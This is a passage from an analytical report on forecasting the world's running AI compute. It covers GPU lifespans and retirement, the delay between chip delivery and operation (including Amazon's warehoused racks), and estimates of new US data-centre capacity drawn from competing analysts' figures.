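Rental demand in 2026 has supported Burry's critics. The cost of renting an H100 rose 45% between December 2025 and October 2026, even though Nvidia had released two newer generations, according to IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*. The A100, launched in 2020, rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour by Zeoli's figures and costs about $0.40 an hour in cash to run. CoreWeave signed a contract in August that keeps A100s working until 2029. AWS chief Matt Garman said in February that the company had never retired an A100 server and had sold out of them, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). The CoreWeave contract is better evidence than Garman's remark, because AWS rents out A100s and so has an interest in making them appear in demand.

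Burry attributes the high rents that old chips are earning to shortages of memory and power, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*. He expects rents to fall when those shortages ease and Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume. He also criticises an Nvidia slide meant to show that old GPUs hold their value because, he says, it uses forecasts of rental income over an assumed eight-year life rather than prices paid for used chips.

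His precedent is the computer-leasing boom of 1968. Leasing companies depreciated IBM mainframes over eight years, while IBM depreciated them over four. The machines kept working, but rents collapsed when IBM launched its next generation, and by 1970 the leasing companies' shares had lost about 80% of their value.

The 2026 rents don't show how long old chips will keep earning, because a shortage would raise their rents either way. Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the accounts aren't proved right just because the chips still work. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 will earn half of its six-year cash in the first two years, whereas the usual depreciation schedule charges the same amount every year. Burry could therefore be right that profits are overstated even if the chips keep running. A forecaster counting chips should give the schedules almost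 no weight and look at rents and running costs instead.

### When owners switch off working chips

An owner with spare power and space gains from running a chip as long as the rent exceeds the running cost. On Zeoli's figures, A100 rents would have to fall by 60–75% to reach that cost. Most of the $0.40 running cost is for space in someone else's data centre, and only about $0.05 is electricity. An owner with an empty data hall of its own would therefore keep running its chips at much lower rents.

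The calculation is different at a site with no spare power, because each kilowatt used by an old chip is unavailable to a new one. Goedecke roughly estimates that a B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times the work. On those numbers, a site with power for 1,000 A100s could run 500 B100s and do 2.5 times as much work. If customers pay the same for work done on either chip, replacement makes sense once the extra income, 1.5 times what the A100s were earning, covers the cost of the new chips. A power shortage can therefore raise the rent of old chips everywhere while also leading the sites shortest of power to replace them.

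Oak Ridge made a similar choice with Titan. The laboratory shut it down seven years after its debut, when it was still the twelfth-fastest supercomputer on the June 2019 world ranking (HPCwire, *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer*, 2019). Its replacement, Summit, was by then the fastest in the world.

Cloud companies have kept GPUs for even longer. Zeoli finds that Google and Microsoft stopped renting out Nvidia's K80 after about seven years, that Microsoft dropped the V100 after eight, and that Google dropped the P100 after nine. None of these withdrawals happened because the chips had stopped working. But these figures are for the last machines to leave service, so the average machine was probably retired earlier. Software also affects when chips are retired. Nvidia ended support for the V100's generation in the August 2025 version of CUDA, the software that programs use to run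 on its GPUs.

A chip that leaves one company's fleet may also be resold and remain part of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that resold chips make up less than a twelfth of the total. If owners sell after three years and the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, the chips old enough to resell are at most 1/2.3³ of the total.

### Building a survival curve

Averaging the ages at which owners retired their chips underestimates how long chips last, because most chips are still running and the average would include only those that were retired early.

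The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. For each year of age, the forecaster divides the number of chips that left service by the number in use at the start of that year, then subtracts the result from one to get the share that survived the year. Multiplying these shares together gives the survival curve. A chip that is now three years old counts only towards the first three years. If a fleet loses 1% of its remaining chips in each of the first four years and 20% in the fifth, the share left after five years is 0.99⁴ × 0.80, or 77%.

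Failures and retirements have different causes, so it is better to draw a survival curve for each and multiply the two. The failure curve can come from records like Delta's and stay fixed, while the retirement curve should change with rents and power. A forecaster without fleet records can use Epoch AI's assumed combined curve, in which 91% of chips are still in use at three years, 75% at four, 50% at five and 25% at six.

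Applying the curve to each year's deliveries gives the number of chips still in use. Suppose deliveries have been growing 2.5-fold a year and reached 100 units in the latest year. The four previous years brought 40, 16, 6.4 and 2.6 units. The newest chips are half a year old on average, the next group a year and a half, and so on. Under Epoch AI's curve, 99.9, 39.6, 15.2, 5.4 and 1.6 units are still in use. Including the few units delivered earlier, the total is 162 of 167 units, or 97%.

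The total of 20 million H100e for the end of 2025 already leaves out Nvidia's older chips, because Epoch AI counts Nvidia's sales only from 2022 onwards. Subtracting those chips again would be a mistake.

### How much retirement matters

Chips more than four years old are what remains of the stock of four years ago. If the stock grows g-fold a year and nobody retires any chips, they make up 1/g⁴ of today's total. That share is 0.8% at 3.3-fold growth, Epoch AI's estimate for the years since 2022, and about 20% at 1.5-fold growth.

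The table adds the share of all chips ever delivered that would be out of use under different average lifespans. It keeps Epoch AI's bell-shaped spread of 1.5 years around each average.

| Growth of the stock per year | Chips over four years old, if none retire | Out of use, 7-year average life | Out of use, 5-year average life | Out of use, 3-year average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 0.8% | 0.1% | 1% | 11% |
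| 2.5-fold | 2.6% | 0.4% | 3% | 15% |
| 1.5-fold | 20% | 7% | 16% | 35% |

Growth has not been steady, but the actual history gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of Nvidia chips at the start of 2022 was about 0.4 million H100e, equal to 2% of the world total four years later. Google's older TPUs would add something to that.

At today's growth rates, the deduction would be large only if chips lasted about three years on average. Goedecke traced the claim that they last no longer than that to an anonymous investor on social media, who was quoting an unnamed Google architect. The A100s still in use in 2026 are good evidence against it. For a forecast starting from the end of 2025, a deduction of 1–3% is reasonable.

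The deduction would take time to grow even if deliveries slowed sharply. If growth dropped at once from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, chips over four years old would make up 4% of the stock after one year, 7% after two, 12% after three and 20% after four. A rough survival curve is therefore enough for a forecast two years ahead, but a forecast for 2030 needs a careful one.

The forecaster also needs to judge why growth slowed. If factories or power companies could not keep up with demand, rents would stay high and most owners would keep their old chips, which supports using the seven-year column. If demand fell short, rents could drop below running costs. The investor Ken Griffin has warned that GPU prices would go into "freefall" if supply overtook demand. Owners would then switch off old chips early, and the loss could approach the figure in the three-year column. At 1.5-fold growth, the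 loss is 7% in the seven-year column and 35% in the three-year column.

Many chips that owners switched off in a slump would still work. Unless they had been scrapped, higher rental prices or a government order could bring them back into use, given power and a place to plug them in. A forecaster estimating emergency supply should therefore deduct failed chips but list switched-off chips separately as a reserve.

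## The delay between delivery and switching on

Retired chips make up only 1–3% of the stock that chipmakers had delivered by the end of 2025. Chips not yet in operation make up much more, probably between a fifth and two-fifths. The deployment lag matters because the stock grows so fast that a large part of it is always only a few months old.

### What happens after the sale

Chips often go first to a server builder, which installs them in servers and mounts the servers in racks. Dell, for example, assembles complete Nvidia GB300 racks, including networking and storage, before sending them to CoreWeave. Each rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

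Moving the racks is slow. According to Flexport (2026), a freight company that sells this service, a rack can weigh 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes), and a bump in the road can shake GPUs loose. Racks also have to arrive in the order crews will install them. Flexport says 57% of projects had construction delays in 2025, and when a building is late, its racks may have to wait in a warehouse.

At the data centre, crews connect each rack to power, cooling and the network. A GB300 rack can draw 142 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*, so it can't start until the building's power and cooling work. Engineers then test the hardware, join the racks into clusters and get the software running.

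### How long it takes

Epoch AI found little detailed evidence on how long the delay lasts. The most useful comes from CoreWeave, which disclosed in May 2025 that about three months passed between receiving hardware and earning money from it. By late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. Neither figure includes the time the hardware spends with the server builder before delivery to CoreWeave.

Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with one quarter as the middle value. Futurum Group's *62% of Data Center Semiconductor Buyers Take 4 or More Months* (2026), a survey of 824 people who choose data-centre chips for their organisations, suggests longer waits. It measured the time from buying a new cluster to its "first production token", the first output for real users. Only 6.2% took under two months, while 38.5% took four to six months, 16.4% six to nine, 4.4% nine to twelve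 and 2.5% a year or more. If everyone else took two to four months, the median wait was about four and a half months.

These times are too long to use directly as a deployment lag. A purchase can come well before delivery, and Futurum's research director, Brendan Burke, attributes much of the wait to engineers adapting software to chips that may already have power. The survey also counts buyers rather than chips, so a firm with one small cluster counts as much as a hyperscaler. The survey is better evidence that waits vary widely than that the typical chip waits four and a half months.

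### From the lag to the number running

The simplest model assumes that every chip waits the same time between delivery and switching on, so the chips running today are those delivered at least one lag ago. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100e by the end of June 2025, 16 million by the end of September and 20 million by the end of December. A one-quarter lag leaves about 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and a two-quarter lag leaves about 12 million. Each extra quarter of lag removes about 4 million H100e, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were using combined.

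When the delivered stock grows at a steady rate, the share running depends only on that rate and the lag:

share running = g^(−L)

Here g is the growth factor per year and L is the lag in years. The table gives the result for several values.

| Growth of the delivered stock per year | Lag of half a quarter | One quarter | Two quarters | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 87% | 76% | 58% | 33% |
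| 2.5-fold | 89% | 80% | 63% | 40% |
| 1.5-fold | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

An owner whose chip stock is growing fast has a smaller share of its chips running than a slow-growing owner, even if both install at the same speed. Epoch AI estimates that Google was running 69% of its chips at the end of 2025 and Meta 74%, assuming the same range of delays for both. Google's chip stock had grown about 3.7-fold in the year and Meta's 2.8-fold. The 90% range for Google's share is wide, from 55% to 88%.

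If deliveries slowed, the stock of running chips would keep growing for a while as installers caught up. With a constant one-quarter lag, a fall in growth from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year would eventually raise the share of delivered chips that are running from 80% to 90%, so a forecast that still assumed 80% would be too low.

### Why one average is not enough

Some chips wait longer than others to be switched on, and this variation affects how many are running. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start almost at once. Suppose the delivered stock is 20 million H100e and triples every year. If every chip waited a year, only the 6.7 million delivered by a year ago would be running. In Epoch AI's example, 11.1 million would be running, made up of the third of all 20 million that started almost at once (6.7 million) and the two-thirds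 of the stock from a year ago that have since left storage (4.4 million).

The total is so much higher because the chips that start at once include a third of the latest deliveries, which are the largest. Using the average wait does not fix the problem. The average in this example is eight months, and a uniform eight-month lag gives 9.6 million, which is still too low. The better method is to sort chips into groups by waiting time, apply the formula to each group and add the results:

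running stock = delivered stock × sum over groups of (group's share × g^(−group's lag))

A more realistic, though still invented, case has 30% of chips waiting half a quarter, 50% one quarter and 20% a year. With the same stock and growth, 14.2 million H100e would be running. Using the median wait of one quarter for every chip gives 15.2 million, which is too high because it leaves out the year-long waits. Using the mean wait of a little over four months gives 13.4 million, which is too low. The long waits are therefore worth estimating separately, even if only roughly.

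Delays also change which chips are running. In early 2025 many GB200 racks, the first large Blackwell systems, overheated, and cloud companies that had received them could not use them for months. Epoch AI concludes that the ratio of running to sold chips was unusually low in the first half of that year. It knows of no similar fault in the GB300. When a new generation starts slowly, older chips make up a larger share of the chips running than of the chips sold, so a forecaster who uses the sales mix will overestimate the running chips' speed per watt.

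### Chips without power or a building

Some delivered chips, known as dark GPUs, sit unused because there is nowhere to run them. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, also uses the term for chips that owners cannot fully use because of poor system design. Chips running below their potential belong with idle capacity, and counting them here too would deduct them twice.

In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company may have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to the investor Tom Tunguz. Nadella said it lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings ready to take the chips.

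In August 2026 the Guardian reported on internal Microsoft documents. According to Arab48's *نقص الرقائق يثير تساؤلات بشأن توسع الشركات في الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the newspaper reported that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips installed, fewer than half a million of them Blackwells. Outside estimates had put its Blackwells at nearly a million. The rest could be in storage, but the outside estimates could also be wrong, and the documents may leave out sites that Microsoft runs for OpenAI. Microsoft rejected the newspaper's conclusions without saying which figures were wrong.

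The most detailed case comes from internal Amazon emails sent in August 2026, whose contents Business Insider published in October. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks that month under a process called Early Rack Receipt, and about $3 billion a month after that. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) explains that AWS used to take ownership of racks only after they reached a data centre. AWS now takes ownership earlier and keeps some racks in "intermediary" warehouses, because some of its American sites do not have enough power. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) adds that some of these sites have floor space for more racks, and that one AWS team saw no clear way to get the incoming racks into data centres.

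Amazon replied that it is "best business practice" to keep finished hardware close to where it will go, and denied that it lacked an overall plan for installing the racks.

The emails value the racks in dollars, so a forecaster has to convert them. Amazon has not disclosed what it pays, but SemiAnalysis's estimate of $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU in a full Blackwell rack comes to $3.2–3.5 million for 72 GPUs. A range of $3–4 million per rack allows for some error:

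- $5 billion buys about 1,250 to 1,670 racks, or 90,000 to 120,000 chips.
- At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 230,000 to 300,000 H100e.
- At 142 kilowatts per rack, they need 180 to 240 megawatts, before counting cooling and other building loads.

These are the deliveries Amazon expected in one month, not a count of idle chips. Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* notes that nobody has published the number of racks in storage, their value or how long they wait. The August batch would be only about a tenth of the computing power that chipmakers were delivering worldwide each month.

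The later deliveries of $3 billion a month would need another 110 to 140 megawatts every month, or 320 to 430 megawatts a quarter. By comparison, RBN Energy reports that Microsoft added nearly a gigawatt for all kinds of computing in the last quarter of 2025. Amazon could plausibly keep up if its building programme went well, but its own infrastructure managers seem less sure. Infobae reports that one of them, Prashant Kalyanaraman, told his team that Amazon would have to build housing in west Texas for plumbers and electricians during the two or three years the projects take.

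Early Rack Receipt also makes a rack count as owned by Amazon several weeks sooner, because Amazon buys it when it reaches the warehouse. An estimate based on Amazon's purchases would then show a longer lag, even if the rack starts work on the same day as before.

### The smaller of chips and power

A site can run only as many chips as it has, and only as many as it can power:

chips running = the smaller of (chips on hand) and (IT power available ÷ IT power per chip)

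Power should count as available only if it reaches a finished, cooled hall. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB300 needs about 2.2 kilowatts of IT power, including its share of the server and networking, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 45,000 of them. An owner with 60,000 would have to leave about 15,000 switched off, while an owner with 30,000 would leave about a third of the power unused.

Newer chips need about 0.83 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, based on the 446,000 H100e and 369 megawatts given in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026). An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts. An owner short of power could therefore replace H100s with stored Blackwells and get about 75% more computing power from the same supply.

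The rule applies to each site separately. Suppose one site has 100 chips and power for 60, and another has 50 chips and power for 90. Together they have 150 chips and power for 150, but only 110 chips can run until someone moves the spare chips. Comparing national totals for power and chips will therefore overstate how many chips are running. Racks still in a warehouse are easier to redirect than racks already installed and connected.

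It isn't always obvious whether a shortage of chips or of power is holding a company back. High rents don't settle it, because either shortage makes chips that are already running more valuable. IBTimes UK reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya attributes the 2026 rise in H100 rents to electricity, but Burry's explanation includes a memory shortage, which would limit the number of chips.

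Stored chips and empty data centres are better evidence of whether chips are the limit. The property firm JLL found only 1% of North American data-centre space vacant in the first half of 2026, for the third year running, according to Data Center World. If chips were the limit, finished data centres would be partly empty while their owners waited for deliveries. Nvidia also agreed to invest $2 billion in Lancium, a power developer, to secure several gigawatts for its customers' projects, according to The Information's *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch*. A chip company has little reason to do this unless it fears that its customers will run out of places to put the chips.

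Most of this evidence points to power and finished buildings as the tighter limit in the United States in late 2026. Morgan Stanley expects American data-centre developers to be 32 gigawatts short through 2028, about a third of what they need, though how much of that gap closes depends on when new sites open. The limit does not apply everywhere. CoreWeave's long contract for its A100s would make little sense at a site where every kilowatt could go to a newer chip. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Patel predicted that power would not stop American growth and that chipmaking equipment would be the main constraint by 2030.

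Both limits can also affect the same company. Amazon competes for scarce Nvidia racks while some of the racks it has obtained sit in warehouses.

### How many chips are in storage

Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, estimates from company accounts that about half of the AI hardware sold since 2023 is not running (*Where're All The AI Chips?*, 2026). According to Xataka's *Tras gastar cientos de miles de millones de dólares en tarjetas*, he calculated that Nvidia and Broadcom had sold more than $560 billion of AI chips and equipment, and that half of it was uninstalled or without power. Infobae gives his range for the idle hardware as $200–300 billion.

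Those sums look less dramatic next to the rate of sales. Nvidia had reported $252 billion of compute revenue by October 2025, so roughly half of the $560 billion must have come in the following three quarters, at about $80–100 billion a quarter. If every chip took one quarter to install, $80–100 billion of hardware would be waiting at any moment even if nothing went wrong. Zitron's range implies a wait of roughly two to three and a half quarters. The low end matches the longest lag in Epoch AI's range, so only the upper part conflicts with it.

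Epoch AI's main argument against a large hidden stockpile is that companies that cannot install chips will eventually stop buying them. If Nvidia's sales are still growing, the industry probably had no severe installation blockage in the recent past. Owners also lose rental income while chips sit in storage. At the $3.96 per chip per hour that SemiAnalysis found for GB300s in August 2025, a rack of 72 would bring in about $200,000 a month, or 5–7% of its purchase price, so few owners would leave one idle for long if they had a choice.

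Epoch AI acknowledges a gap in this argument, which is that buyers may keep ordering chips they can't install for a while, to hold their place in the queue. Amazon seems to be doing this. Zitron goes further and accuses Nvidia of "channel stuffing", or pushing buyers to take more than they need, but TechRadar's *The gaming GPU shortage might be happening for a reason* advises caution about this theory, and the emails do not show it. Amazon's free cash flow over the previous twelve months fell from minus $7.6 billion in June to minus $42.4 billion in September, but it still plans to spend more in 2027 than in 2026. Strong sales in 2026 are therefore good evidence that chips sold in 2024 are running, but much weaker evidence that chips sold in the past two or three quarters are.

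The documented cases fall well short of Zitron's total. Xataka reports that he puts Microsoft's unused GPUs at $50–100 billion. Even if all the half-million Blackwells missing from the Guardian's documents existed and were in warehouses, they would have cost only $22–25 billion. Amazon's Early Rack Receipt would have brought in about $8 billion of racks by the end of September, and some of those must have gone on to data centres. Microsoft's total power is also weak evidence of unused GPUs. Xataka cites a report that only about 2 of the company's 12 gigawatts go to AI chips, but the rest also runs ordinary servers, cooling and other equipment in its buildings.

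Zitron's figure for new data centres looks too low as well. In *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, a March 2026 post on his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he estimated that about 3 gigawatts of IT power came online in 2025. OpenAI went from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts that year, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic added about 1.1 gigawatts and xAI about 0.3. Those three would have used 2.7 of the 3 gigawatts, leaving about 0.3 for Google, Meta, Microsoft's own products and all of China.

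A one-quarter lag is still the best central assumption, but long delays should get more weight than in 2025 because there is now direct evidence of large buyers taking racks before they have power for them. In mid-2026, when the delivered stock was about 32 million H100e, a one-quarter lag gives about 25 million running. Epoch AI's range gives 20 to 28 million. Zitron's upper figure would mean about 15 million, which is unlikely but possible.

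An emergency forecast should list chips that have been delivered but not yet switched on in a separate category, as it should for retired chips. These unused new deliveries are mostly fast, recent models, and a government that could redirect electricity might start some of them sooner than any factory could make more.

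## Forecasting new data-centre capacity

Where power and finished buildings are the tighter limit, the number of chips running next year depends on construction. Developers announce far more capacity than they build. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), the energy research firm Rystad Energy reports that they have announced 300 gigawatts of American capacity for 2027–2030 and expects only 121 to arrive.

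### From a list of projects to gigawatts

Rystad weights each project by its operator, customer and power supply. A forecaster with less data can do something similar using the stage each project has reached: announced, permitted, equipment ordered, under construction or powered. Each stage gets a chance of completion and a typical delay, and the forecaster adds up the results:

capacity running by a date = sum over projects of (planned capacity × chance of completion × chance that a completed project is running by then)

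The table applies this to an invented list of data-centre projects totalling 20 gigawatts, which developers say will all open by the end of 2027. The percentages are placeholders.

| Stage in December 2026 | Planned GW | Chance of completion | If completed, running by end of 2027 | If completed, running by end of 2028 | Expected GW, end of 2027 | Expected GW, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
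| Announced | 8 | 30% | 5% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Permitted | 4 | 60% | 15% | 50% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Equipment ordered | 3 | 85% | 40% | 80% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Under construction | 4 | 97% | 70% | 95% | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Powered | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 20 | | | | 5.2 | 8.4 |

Developers would eventually finish about 12 of the 20 gigawatts, but only 5 on time. Sites under construction make up a fifth of the list but supply half of the on-time capacity. Doubling the assumed chance that announced projects are completed adds only 0.1 gigawatts by the end of 2027, so a one-year forecast depends mostly on accurate estimates for sites under construction.

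Figures for the share of planned capacity that opens are hard to find. Rystad's totals imply that about two-thirds of the 109 gigawatts planned for 2027–28 will open by the end of 2030, and about a quarter of the 191 gigawatts planned for 2029–30. Rystad also expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the 2027–28 capacity it expects to open past its planned year, so a little under half of all the capacity planned for those two years would open on time. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports figures from the research firm GlobalData for projects at the earliest stage. Of 583 projects announced in 2025, 526 had not begun construction, and GlobalData rated only 31 of those as highly likely to go ahead.

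Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a post for SemiAnalysis, that a project leaves the riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a definite power supply and approved permits. Equipment orders are another sign that a project is serious, because they cost money. Suppliers of on-site power systems commonly want 10–15% up front to hold a place in the queue.

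Large sites open in phases, so a forecast needs to list each phase separately. Cloudburst, a 1.2-gigawatt project in Texas, was due to open only 50 megawatts in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that counted the full 1.2 gigawatts in that year.

The sum also leaves out unannounced projects, some of which will open within a two-year horizon. Its range will be too narrow if the forecaster treats projects as independent, because a single permit pause or shortage of electrical transformers can delay many of them together.

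Most pipeline figures give the power of the whole facility. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts this to IT power by dividing by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators. A gigawatt at a hyperscaler's site therefore provides about 830 megawatts of IT power, enough to run about a million H100e at 0.83 kilowatts each if the whole site is used for AI.

### How long construction takes

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date when each large American site starts land clearing or construction, when it first shows signs of operation, and when it reaches one gigawatt. Images show when a roof is finished but rarely when the servers start, so Epoch AI assumes 150 days between the two for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI waits for evidence of both.

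By this rule, a building needs its roof by about 3 August to be running by the end of the year. The 150 days already include rack installation, so a forecaster who uses them should not also add the one-quarter deployment lag.

The 150 days are a single default with no uncertainty range, and a site's power is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates IT power from the number and size of the cooling units, and expects the estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. This method does not work for standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside.

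Epoch AI's range for build times, from construction to operation, is just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). In an older essay, Epoch AI estimated lead times of one to two years for a $3 billion data centre and two to three years for one costing $10–30 billion, with each tenfold increase in investment adding about a year.

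SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, followed 138 American projects due in 2025 for its *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026). It found that large projects went up as fast as smaller ones, and that the median build was five months shorter than its older data had suggested. But SynMax timed only construction, while Epoch AI's estimate starts when a company decides to build. Large projects could spend their extra year finding power, permits and money before construction starts.

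Construction times can differ even between buildings at the same site. Cleanview, which tracks data centres, reports in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that the developer Crusoe finished the first two buildings at Abilene, Texas, in 12 months, the fastest Cleanview had measured. Crusoe began the next two in March 2025 and planned to finish them in a year, but they were still not online in June 2026. A forecast extrapolated from the first two buildings would have been months too early.

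### The dispute over 2026

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity due that year would not open by the end of December. Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, counted at least 16 gigawatts due in 2026 at about 140 large sites, of which only 5 gigawatts was under construction. The other 11 showed no visible progress, although such sites usually take 12–18 months to build. Wang also reported that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was delayed.

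Sightline Climate's press release (2026) gave the estimate for the whole world. By April, Bloomberg had applied it to about 12 gigawatts planned in the United States. TechRadar repeated the claim under the title *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*, although Sightline had found only nine cancellations in its whole database, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Wang still expected 2026 to beat the previous year's record of nearly 6 gigawatts.

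SemiAnalysis disagreed sharply. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, its forecast of hyperscalers' capacity at their own North American sites by the end of 2026 changed by about 1% over the six months to June, and its forecast for sites leased from developers changed by less than 5%. They argued that Sightline's list missed much of the construction, since the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under way in the United States. They also argued that most of the 11 gigawatts had never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. SemiAnalysis had forecast from the start that such projects would open in 2028 or later.

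The comparison with the two hyperscalers is fair only if all of their 5 gigawatts was due in 2026. Sightline's own numbers are better evidence that its list was incomplete. If 30–50% of the 16 gigawatts slipped, 8 to 11 gigawatts would open, which is 3 to 6 more than Sightline could see under construction in February. Sites usually take at least a year to build, so new projects could not fill that gap by December unless developers built much faster than usual. Otherwise, work must have already started on some of the 11 gigawatts that Sightline had not seen under construction.

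Other analysts used different lists. SynMax found nearly 600 projects with claimed 2026 dates. The investment bank Jefferies put planned American capacity at 24 gigawatts, with some of it counted twice, according to WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026).

| Source | Area | Planned for 2026 | Under construction | Expected to open in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, February | World, sites over 50 MW | 16 GW | 5 GW | 8–11 GW |
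| Bloomberg, from Sightline's data, April | United States | 12 GW | 5 GW | – |
| SynMax, April | United States | over 30 GW | – | about 10 GW |
| Jefferies, June | United States | 24 GW | 12 GW | – |

SynMax estimated that two-thirds of the capacity planned for 2026 would not open that year, and Sightline estimated at most half, but both expected roughly 10 gigawatts to open. The percentage depends mainly on how many weak projects each list includes, so it is better to forecast and compare the gigawatts expected to open.

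SemiAnalysis's steady forecast doesn't contradict Sightline either, since a forecast can stay steady and still be wrong. The forecast also left out speculative projects, so their delays could not change it, and hyperscalers' own sites are the most likely to open on time. Latitude Media reports that Sightline, too, saw the worst delays among smaller and newer developers.

Both firms have something to sell. Sightline used its estimate to launch a newsletter, and its clients include the utilities Southern Company and NextEra. SemiAnalysis charges for the model it defends in its post, and outsiders cannot check the revisions without paying.

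### How 2026 turned out

Nobody had a full-year count by early December 2026, and some apparent updates contained nothing new. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported an outlook from a firm called Currence, with figures identical to Sightline's from February.

The best evidence comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency tracked 93 purpose-built AI sites worldwide, whose potential capacity had grown tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts in September 2026. If the growth rate was steady, about 12 gigawatts of that came in the last year. That is slightly more than the top of the range implied by Sightline's estimate, even without counting ordinary data centres. A record year therefore looks very likely, though many projects could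 still miss their dates.

SemiAnalysis also cites CoreWeave as proof of its accuracy. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that they successfully predicted the company would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026, twice the 850 megawatts it had earlier. In June, however, 1.7 gigawatts was only CoreWeave's own target, so the match showed only that the two forecasts agreed. SemiAnalysis's warning in late 2025 about Core Scientific, which had promised CoreWeave 250 megawatts by the end of that year, is better evidence. October satellite images showed several of the buildings without cooling equipment, and SemiAnalysis warned clients of delays before CoreWeave reported its results.

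### Two projects that slipped

Nebius, a cloud company, is developing a 300-megawatt site in New Jersey with the builder DataOne. In March 2025 the companies promised 25 megawatts by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. Late deliveries from a few suppliers stretched the first 50-megawatt phase from four months to six, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. In September, an executive said delivery was imminent, but satellite images showed only enough chillers on the roof for 25 megawatts. The first 25 megawatts were ready around October. On 15 December, crews were still installing the second batch of chillers, so the site had about a quarter of the capacity promised for the end of the year.

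SemiAnalysis estimates that the full 50 megawatts were ready in January or February 2026, after ten or eleven months, which is still fast by the industry's standards. The outer building went up very quickly, and the delay came from fitting the cooling and electrical equipment, so a forecaster counting finished buildings would have overestimated the site's capacity. DataOne also needs an air permit for 400 megawatts of gas engines for later phases, and Cleanview says regulators have repeatedly blocked the permit.

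Oracle's delay in New Mexico is much longer. The company plans a 2.45-gigawatt campus there, called Project Jupiter, for OpenAI. The original design used two gas-fired power plants, and the requested nitrogen oxide limit for each was just under 250 tons a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons but still need a new gas pipeline.

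In March, New Mexico's land office refused the pipeline a route across state land. In April, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) objected that it lacked clearance from the state's historic-preservation office. The deadline for fixing this passed in May, and FERC began a full review. In June, Oracle still told investors that its customer would get the site in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis had moved its forecast for first power to 2029. According to The Week's *Data centers*, by October Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, which can protect a company from penalties for events outside its control.

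Oracle had money and a customer, so the project would have scored well on most checklists. A forecaster should treat a site that still needs approval for one pipeline as no further along than that pipeline. The site might still have a high chance of completion, but its expected contribution to capacity in 2027 would be close to zero.

### What the Texas queue shows

A developer that wants grid power asks the grid operator for a connection and waits while engineers study whether the system can supply it. In April 2026 the Texas operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, over 87% of them data centres, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The state's record peak demand is about 85 gigawatts. Raman (2026) reports in *Half of US data center pipeline is stalled* that the queue had reached about 474 gigawatts by August.

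These requests are poor evidence of what developers will build. Many developers apply in several places at once to see which site gets power first, so one planned data centre can appear as several requests. SemiAnalysis classes 311 gigawatts of the Texas data-centre requests as phantom demand. The remaining requests in the April queue, about 46 gigawatts, have no guaranteed opening date.

The length of the queue also depends on how fast requests leave it. ERCOT stopped approving large data-centre connections in August while it carried out an audit, so the queue could have kept growing without any rise in demand.

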